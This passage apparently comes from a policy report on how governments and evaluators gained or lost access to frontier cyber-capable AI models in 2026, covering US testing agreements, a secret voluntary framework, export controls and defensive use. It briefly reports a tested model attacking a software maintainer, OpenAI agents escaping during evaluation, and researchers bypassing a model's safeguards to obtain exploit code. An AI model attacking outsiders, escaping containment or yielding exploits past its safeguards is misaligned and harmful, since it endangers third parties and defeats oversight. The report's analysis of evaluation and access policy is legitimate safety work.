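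- model manipulation
- jailbreaks and other safety bypasses
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise
- access persistence.

The matrix gives each combination an indicative severity. For each kind of risk, the paper suggests technical, procedural or contractual controls and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both. It treats weaponization of a model as a possible result of the seven risks.

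The matrix helps developers decide how to give an evaluator enough access for a particular test and no more, which the three access levels leave open. An evaluator studying next-token probabilities for two weeks does not need the training data or an account that still works in the third week. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers, record every query and close the account automatically without making the measurements less informative. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the security risks with methods that other industries already use, but they need staff with the time and experience to do it.

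Google supported the project by Hurel and colleagues, and staff from frontier developers joined its workshops. The project also leaves out government regulators and open models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that government testing could attract attackers if it leaves a large collection of sensitive model details in federal systems. A tested model can also endanger outsiders. During AISI's exercise in July, Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer. Cutting the test environment off from the internet would have protected the maintainer, but restricting the evaluator's account would not have.

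### What the American agreements provide

The US centre that tests models has agreements with five developers. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from May 2026. MeriTalk reports that the centre has renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

According to NIST, the agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where officials can use secret knowledge that they couldn't give to a company. NIST's announcement doesn't mention access to a model's internals, so on the public evidence the centre has a good form of black-box access, although the agreements may permit more.

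The public learns much less about the testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. A foreign ministry can learn that the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations without learning what most of them found.

The centre's independence has also come into question. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Such reporting wouldn't by itself change a test score, but outsiders may trust a reassuring result less if they suspect that political staff saw it first.

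### What the June order asks for

President Trump set up a second arrangement on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order required officials to complete two tasks within 60 days.

The first was to create a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered for being unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

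The second was to design a voluntary framework with three steps. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. They can then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to those partners, and the public may have to wait longer. Thirty calendar days contain about 20 to 22 working days, so the American maximum is close to the minimum that the EU's code considers appropriate for most outside evaluations. OpenAI announced access to Astra for its small group of testers on 1 September, so a full 30-day period would have begun on 2 August, four days before the company concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical capability. Developers may therefore have to offer models for review before they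 know whether the models are dangerous.

The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence or prior approval for AI models. Trump had dropped an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before a planned signing. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) writes that he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Officials had also considered a 90-day review, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

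Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive to Anthropic, and within 90 minutes the company suspended public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, alleges that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. The government first restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of trusted partners, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Officials also pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of its GPT-5.6 models, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's Brad Smith* (2026).

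After that, a company deciding whether to volunteer had good reason to consider the consequences of refusing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had already described the order as voluntary "in form" but with mandatory implications.

### A secret framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and went through it with selected companies three days later. The AI Now Institute, a research group, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those allowed to know the details. The White House did not plan to publish it.

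Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources, reported leaked details of the US voluntary system. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or the risks. Several parts of the administration take part in each review, during which the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they planned to release. This lets testers see nearly what users will get, but the government learns about the model later in its development.

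The framework excludes open models, which is a serious gap for early warning because attackers can use them most freely. Chinese developers would probably not submit their models to the NSA anyway, but American companies also publish weights. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the next day that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

#### What the lawsuit obtained

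Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over democratic institutions, requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people ask for federal records. It wanted the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms and the legal authority behind it, but not the classified tests or thresholds. It sued four agencies on 1 September.

The first release, in mid-September, had 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely blacked out. The nonprofit then narrowed its request, but on 30 October the government withheld all 30 of the records it had found. It did have to describe them in an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

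- a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May
- 28 emails and letters, totalling 46 pages, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release.

The oldest listed message about trusted partners is from 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules. The government says it chose the partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. If those lists came from the developers, as seems likely, a small water company that wasn't already a customer would have had little chance of early access. When asked for the framework's legal authority, the government cited the draft order.

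The government claims that releasing the framework could cause grave damage to national security, and it relies on an exemption that applies only to properly classified information. But according to Protect Democracy, a White House official had acknowledged in August that the framework wasn't classified, while insisting that the administration didn't have to share it with everyone. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless officials classified the framework later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim in the documents it reviewed.

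#### Who loses from the secrecy

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still changing. They have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would then mean less. Publishing the questions might also show attackers which methods the NSA considers most dangerous.

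Neither argument is a reason to keep companies from reading the rules for taking part. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, also criticised the decision. Protect Democracy says that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for failures such as the July escape of OpenAI's agents, so they may repeat its tests or fail to cover the gaps it has left.

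More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The Next Web reports that they argued secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. Companies at the August meeting could plan a release around the rules, while a smaller competitor, its investors and its customers had to guess whether its next model might be covered and how long a review would take. A cybersecurity firm outside the trusted group also has to compete with firms that may have used a new model for weeks.

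The framework also burdens the large companies, which may have to hold back a finished model for 30 days. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside it. The secrecy may make little practical difference to a developer far below the frontier, but it matters more to one that is catching up and will need to know the rules before it crosses the threshold. While the list of partners and the criteria remain secret, outsiders can't measure the advantage or check whether officials are using it to reward particular companies.

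### Should the law require testing?

The administration produced its voluntary testing framework in 60 days, while the EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement. The administration can also change the terms as models change, without waiting for Congress.

Cooperation may produce better tests, too. Developers already give the centre versions of their models with fewer safeguards, and evaluators need the developer's engineers to explain how to get the best performance from a model. A company under a legal duty may hand over only what the law requires and have its lawyers answer questions. Trump's own concern was competition with China, and *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Without a licensing power, officials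 also have one fewer way to block a company they dislike.

The events of June weaken that last argument, since officials stopped two models without a licensing law. Fortune (2026) reports that critics see something like a licensing system without legislation or clear rules. The Congressional Research Service also notes that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The company whose model would do worst in testing has the most reason to decline.

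On 8 December, Microsoft called in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) for a law requiring governments to test the models that define the frontier before release. It argues that these models may have new capabilities and poorly understood risks, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that private evaluators lack. Microsoft would keep internal and independent testing as well, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. It also wants legislation to give governments graduated powers in advance, from demanding information and further tests to restricting computing power.

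Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that under the plan, officials could halt frontier releases by mid-2027. That goes well beyond a duty to submit a model for testing. A law could require testing and a published summary but leave the release decision to the developer, or it could let an agency stop the release. The second option protects the public better if the agency's judgement is good, but does more damage if the agency refuses a release wrongly or for political reasons.

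Microsoft has an interest in which models Congress covers, because a duty limited to the very best models would currently fall mostly on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But its complaint about unpredictable rules is reasonable. Its president, Brad Smith, said in July that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and that businesses couldn't plan without rules. If the government is going to stop releases anyway, a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal seems better than a directive that gives a company 90 minutes.

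A mandatory test can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a proposal that would require the centre to test every frontier model but wouldn't let it block a release. The developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline, so the requirement would depend on the centre having enough staff to finish on time.

Suppose five developers each release six covered models a year, and each test takes one team four weeks. The centre then needs 120 team-weeks a year, or about three teams working 46 weeks each. Three teams are enough if releases are evenly spaced, but if five models arrive in the same month, two will reach the deadline without the test the law requires. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

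A legal duty doesn't solve the separate problem of independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. The federation would keep the scheme voluntary but bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost.

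In early December, six companies that had signed a White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The listed commitment doesn't specify a level of access, so a company could meet it by giving an auditor a week of ordinary queries.

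## Access across borders in 2026

An American agency that wants to test an American model needs only the developer's agreement. During 2026, foreign governments increasingly needed the US government's consent as well as the developer's. The clearest example is access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

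Foreign governments and companies wanted these models for two purposes, defence and evaluation. Access for defence lets an organisation use a model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems, which can take many months. Access for evaluation lets a tester measure what the model can do, preferably before release and with the safeguards off, and a few weeks may be enough. A country can easily have one kind of access without the other. Its banks may be using a model for defence while its government has no independent measure of how dangerous the model is. An institute that has measured the danger also can't pass the model on to a hospital that needs to secure its systems.

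### Anthropic chooses its partners

On 7 April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to develop the same ability soon, so it kept the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 launch partners, all American, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model.

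Britain's AISI received Mythos Preview for evaluation and published its results the same month. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the institute had been running the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos fairly with older models. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Any government could read that result, even without access to the model. By 1 June, according to The Next Web, British financial institutions had Mythos too, so both they and Britain's evaluators had access before any EU body did.

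In May, OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its new cyber model, while the AI Office's talks with Anthropic had produced nothing, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic reportedly agreed in mid-May to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. A briefing provides neither kind of access, but it can alert central banks to a problem.

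After four or five meetings with Anthropic, Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May to press their case. That weekend the company offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a place in Glasswing (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much Anthropic could see of EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Defence access always raises this question, because a model on a company's servers can examine a network only if someone sends the company details of that network. An evaluator can test the model on an invented network instead.

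On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that many of them run power, water or health services, or maintain software that others rely on, and that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Favouring such organisations is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it works against small countries. An attack on the national power company of a country with five million people would affect far fewer than 100 million, however badly those people would suffer. Such a country benefits mainly when a larger partner fixes software that the country also uses.

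Money was a smaller obstacle. Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each simulated network attack, and using all of them would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at those prices. Many poor countries could afford a few such runs, but they would still need Anthropic's approval and staff to fix what the model found.

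### The June cut-off

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners on 9 June, together with Fable 5, a public version of the same model with much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, so foreign partners still using Mythos Preview presumably kept their access.

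The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. When the company gave the same exploit task to older and weaker models, all of them succeeded, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government never published its own case. But if the comparison is right, attackers could easily get elsewhere whatever the order denied them.

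Nationality was also a poor test of whether a user was dangerous. Under the order, a security engineer at a London bank lost access while an American criminal was still entitled to it.

On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with officials on access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Foreign customers have no way of knowing what would satisfy "US interests" next time, although they can check whether a safeguard works.

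OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to customers the US government had approved (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, American customers lost the models too, and their complaints may have helped to end the controls quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider internal controls for checking users' nationality. If developers adopt such checks, Washington could cut off only foreigners, and Americans would have much less reason to object.

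Anthropic also made promises to the US government. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, with engineers to help them. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) and show them its reports on attackers before publication. It made no matching promises to other governments, so the US government will probably be further ahead of its allies in what it knows about the next model like Mythos.

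### Washington's list and Britain's place in the queue

In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official replied that the White House didn't approve releases by private companies (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Both statements could be true, since approving a list of early users is different from approving a release. The index of withheld documents that Protect Democracy later obtained supports CNBC's account.

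ENISA had received Mythos 5 by 10 September, just over three months after the offer. It didn't get the newer version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The public reports don't show how much of the delay was due to the negotiations and how much to the cut-off.

In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. On the shorter estimate, ENISA had 184 days from the offer before that happened, and it spent 101 of them waiting for access. It had other models to use in the meantime. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) notes that OpenAI had given it GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also had GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. An agency with two suppliers can keep working when one of them is unavailable, though in June Washington was restricting both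 companies at once.

Two weeks later the restrictions extended to Britain's AISI, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report in which a senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model and explained that "they're American companies". According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models.

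The request concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had gone on sale on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. AISI could have bought a subscription, but it lost the chance to test the models before release and probably also lost access to versions without safeguards.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision and that developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). No official publicly explained why. The reversal seems to have taken effect, because AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release on 9 November.

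| When | Who received access | Purpose | Model | Who gave permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11 American partners and over 40 other organisations | Defence | Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| April | Britain's AISI | Evaluation | Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| May | European Commission | Unclear | OpenAI's cyber model | OpenAI |
| By 1 June | British financial institutions | Defence | Mythos | Anthropic |
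| From 2 June | About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Defence | Mythos Preview | Anthropic, after consulting the US government |
| 26 June | Selected American organisations | Defence | Mythos 5 | US government |
| By 10 September | ENISA | Defence and testing | Mythos 5 | Anthropic, probably with US approval |
| From October | Britain's AISI | Evaluation before release | New American models | Developers, with no US objection |

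In April, a foreign institution needed one company's approval for access. By autumn, it could also need an American official to approve, or at least not to object. No low-income country is named in any of these announcements, although Anthropic didn't publish a full list of its partners.

### The case for keeping the models close

Every organisation that can use Mythos with fewer safeguards is another place where an attacker could steal a password. Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations in two months. Anthropic can close a stolen account, so the damage is less lasting than if someone stole the model's weights. But an attacker with a model this strong may need only a few hours to do harm.

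Copying is a bigger danger because it affects everyone. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Leicht (2026), in *Cut Off*, cites reports that distillation explains part of the success of developers such as China's DeepSeek, which he puts six to nine months behind the frontier. If wide access to a model lets others copy it a month sooner, attackers get the capability a month sooner and every state loses a month of warning, including states that never had the model. Restricting access could therefore protect even the countries it excludes. This is the best argument for restriction, but it applies mainly to public releases, where a copier can open many ordinary accounts. Keeping a model from a water company in Portugal or from Britain's testers would do little to prevent copying.

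American officials also have a reason to want access first. If a new model finds security flaws in American power plants, they will want to repair those flaws before anyone else can find them. Leicht describes a less friendly motive. An intelligence agency that holds a stock of secret flaws would want to know which ones a new model can find, so that it can use them before everyone installs the fixes. That would give the United States an advantage but hurt everyone whose systems stayed vulnerable, including Americans.

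Computing power is also limited. Serving a frontier model to one more customer takes chips that could have served another, and Leicht expects American firms to push for priority access to them.

### The case for sharing them

Much of the software that Glasswing's partners repair is used worldwide, so countries outside the programme also benefit if they install the fixes, which weakens the complaint that they have been left with nothing. But no American company has much reason to examine the payroll system that a local firm wrote for a small country's health ministry. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had reached about 200 of them, or roughly one in a thousand.

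More access would create more repair work, though. The first 50 or so partners found over 10,000 serious flaws, about 200 each, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A ministry with two programmers might get a list of weaknesses it couldn't repair for a year, and attackers would have reason to steal that list. Access to the model makes sense for such a ministry only if it comes with help with repairs.

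Independent checking needs far fewer participants. A company that warns about its own model is also advertising it, and Anthropic announced plans to sell shares to the public in the same week that it expanded Glasswing. AISI's April results gave other governments a reason to take the warning seriously and also showed the limits of what the model had done. American agencies can do similar tests but publish little. When Washington keeps a model from AISI, it deprives many other governments of independent test results they can read.

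Wide access also affects whether allies trust American suppliers. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that if the United States refuses to share frontier AI and China offers it, middle powers should be willing to switch sides, and should question why they still send the United States AI chips and support it militarily. Governments are more likely to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup, since few would give up a military alliance over a model that was unavailable for 18 days. A backup costs little and becomes more attractive with each cut-off, and American developers can't monitor or restrict anyone who uses it.

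The case for restriction is strongest when it keeps a model without safeguards from organisations that can't protect their accounts. Restricting a testing institute like AISI is the hardest to justify, because few of its staff have access and it already works with British intelligence. The US government might reasonably ask for a week's head start to repair its own systems, but an open-ended delay would leave its allies to learn about the model from the companies selling it.

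### Align or coordinate

Nine days before the cut-off, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, set out two choices for middle powers. They can align with the United States or China, offering energy, public data or favourable treatment in return for access, or they can coordinate with each other. Chatham House prefers coordination and warns that alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

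The cut-off proved that warning right almost at once. The order made no exception for allies, and Britain, one of the closest, later had to wait behind American agencies for new models. Alignment with Washington may still have helped later. Washington reversed its September request within about three weeks, and might have been slower for a country it cared less about. This is a guess, because there is no public explanation for the reversal.

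Coordination would probably not have kept the models running either. The EU already negotiates for 27 countries, and its agency waited more than three months. But coordination can preserve what governments have already learned. AISI's results on Mythos Preview remained public throughout June, and agencies that shared their findings could have kept using them. Chatham House wants to strengthen an existing network for sharing information about AI risks so that it can also send response teams across borders. The network's members include the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Chatham House also suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for use in a crisis.

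A small, poor state has little to offer a superpower in exchange for access, and any access it did obtain could end within hours. Joining a network could give it warnings, test results and perhaps a visiting response team, even if it has no frontier model and nothing to trade. But this depends on better-informed members choosing to share what they know, and in a crisis they will look after their own hospitals first.

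### Find something the United States needs

In a Carnegie analysis, Winter-Levy and colleagues describe four possible futures, based on how fast AI progresses and how large the gap is between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has a reason to restrict its best models and the ability to do so. They call this future "Chokepoint World", see its beginnings in the June cut-off, and advise some middle powers to control a part of the AI supply chain that the United States would be reluctant to lose.

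If progress is slow and the gap between the best models and open-weight ones is large, Washington can still restrict access, but other countries have years to build bargaining power. If progress is fast and the gap is small, open-weight models soon match the best ones, so an American refusal to grant access matters less. But attackers get those models just as quickly, and supply-chain leverage over Washington won't stop them. Slow progress and a small gap would be easiest for most countries, since they would have time to prepare and could download the tools they needed.

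AI models' hacking ability improved quickly in 2026, but open-weight models were only a few months behind frontier models. A country that lost access to frontier models in June was therefore at a temporary disadvantage, although those few months are most of the time in which a head start helps defenders.

The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. The June order still applied to both countries' citizens. Their leverage evidently didn't deter it, perhaps because the officials who wrote it were focused on one company's safeguards and gave little thought to foreign suppliers. A chip embargo is also an impractical response to an 18-day interruption, because it would take weeks to organise and would hurt the country that imposed it. Such leverage is more useful for preventing a permanent ban or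 negotiating guarantees in advance.

Leicht suggests one such guarantee, in which an allied country gives American companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for contracts that promise access to their frontier models. A company that breaks its promise loses the power supply to an expensive data centre, so it has a financial reason to lobby against any US government order that would force it to do so. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that a country might offer about a gigawatt of data centres, built within one to two years.

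Anthropic complied with the June order within 90 minutes, so a contract of this kind would not have kept Mythos 5 running that evening, though it might have shortened the interruption. Forethought, a research group, adds that wide adoption gives others more to lose by cutting a country off. But the government issued the order even though, by Anthropic's account, it meant recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

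These strategies offer a poor state very little. A gigawatt is more than the total generating capacity of some low-income countries, such as Sierra Leone. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but that gives it more influence over battery makers than over AI developers. According to Reed's introduction to an interview with him, Leicht later suggested that allied middle powers build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That would give excluded countries another possible supplier, but they would still have to ask someone else for access.

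Open-weight models are more useful to these countries. A country can download one without permission and use it to look for weaknesses in its own systems, and running it is cheap. But attackers get the model on the same day, so the download itself gives the country no warning time.

### Pay attention earlier

Leicht made a different complaint in *The Awareness Gap*, written before Mythos existed. He argued that middle powers were losing influence because their leaders underestimated how fast AI was advancing, and said that controls on who may use frontier models were a likely next step. In *Cut Off*, published on 13 May 2026, 30 days before the order, he predicted that access would soon become scarce and selective, and that Washington would eventually use it as leverage in unrelated disputes.

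A government that believed him in May could not have prevented the order. Britain, which he considers the country most aware of what AI progress means, lost access to both models like everyone else. But without needing American consent, an alert government could have limited the damage by asking its banks to scan their most important systems first, arranging a second supplier and testing an open-weight model as a backup.

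Leicht doubted that any single event would spur middle powers to act, because he expected them to fall behind gradually. Events in June may have proved him partly wrong. By October, Winter-Levy and colleagues described foreign governments as scrambling to respond, though Leicht would want to see what those governments do, since he distrusts announcements of new strategies and units. He also advises the United States to have its most trusted security officials explain AI progress to allies, because European policymakers suspect company executives of commercial motives. After June and September, those officials may find it harder to convince allies that they are disinterested.

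Awareness is the cheapest of these strategies, and the only one a poor state can begin alone. One or two officials could read the published tests and work out which of the country's systems use the affected software. But Leicht wrote mainly for advanced economies, whose leaders have much more money and bargaining power than those of a poor state to use once they understand the problem.

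## Preparing before a capability spreads

A government that has read the published tests and knows which of its systems are exposed has a few months before attackers gain the capabilities tested. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still build defences.

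Toner argues that although the best model of the day gets more expensive each year, matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A government trying to keep terrorists from using AI to break into a power grid could at first watch a few huge computing clusters, but within a couple of years it would have to watch people with gaming computers. Toner therefore expects permanent restriction to fail, and to become more invasive as it fails.

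She would lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier and ending it later. Evaluators can start it earlier by recognising a dangerous ability sooner, and developers can delay its end by temporarily holding back open releases. Both give a state more warning time, but the state still has to use that time to prepare.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures by the point at which they interrupt an attack. Its example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends an employee a convincing, personalised email to get into a company's systems. The company can hide its staff's contact details to make the email harder to send (avoidance). It can require a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files (defence). It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in can't tell which secrets are real (remedy).

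Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, put them into practice and measure whether they worked. They note that society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a government will mostly have to rely on people and powers it already has.

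### Giving defenders the model first

Developers can also use the buffer by giving defenders a new model before attackers have a comparable one, as Project Glasswing did with Claude Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American firms that had the model with Chinese and Russian technology firms that didn't. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

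The share fell because more flaws were disclosed, while the number exploited stayed the same. If a firm discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14, the share is 1.4%. If it then discloses 2,500 and attackers still use 14, the share drops to 0.56%, even though no attacks were prevented. So the study is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. The benefit may come later, since attackers can no longer count on finding the extra flaws first.

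Firms outside the programme got some indirect help. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, faced new competition from the participating firms' own staff. Researchers who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

Results were worse for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects and reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. The company expected many more fixes soon, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a finder publishes a flaw. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the low number of fixes "weird" and objected that the company was withholding the details.

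In early September, more than 90 days later, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger still marked only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, still under 2%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the counts come from Anthropic's own records. Many of the findings are also minor. Among those rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

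Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies repairing their own code did much better, using a weaker public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Early access therefore helps most where someone is paid to make the repairs. A government could bring the same benefit to open-source software by paying maintainers, which doesn't require access to any model.

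### From a warning to a repaired hospital

Suppose a government learns that a new model is good at finding software flaws, and a researcher uses it to examine the program that the country's hospitals use to exchange medical images. The model reports a serious flaw. Someone has to confirm it, because the model can be wrong. In the open-source scan, reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious, and about 9% weren't real.

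The software's maker then writes a fix. Anthropic reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to fix, but this presumably leaves out flaws that hadn't been fixed yet. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's role in finding and repairing flaws, found that in one sample of advisories, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

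Next, the hospitals install the fix. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which covers an annual study of data breaches. Finally, the hospitals check that the fix worked. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

The table adds up these times for a slow fix of 107 days and a fast fix of 14 days. The week for confirming the flaw and the week for the final check are assumptions.

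| Step | Who does it | Time needed | Day finished, slow fix | Day finished, fast fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm and report the flaw | Researcher | 7 days | 7 | 7 |
| Write the fix | Software maker | 107 or 14 days | 114 | 21 |
| Install it | Hospitals | 43 days | 157 | 64 |
| Check that it worked | Hospitals | 7 days | 164 | 71 |

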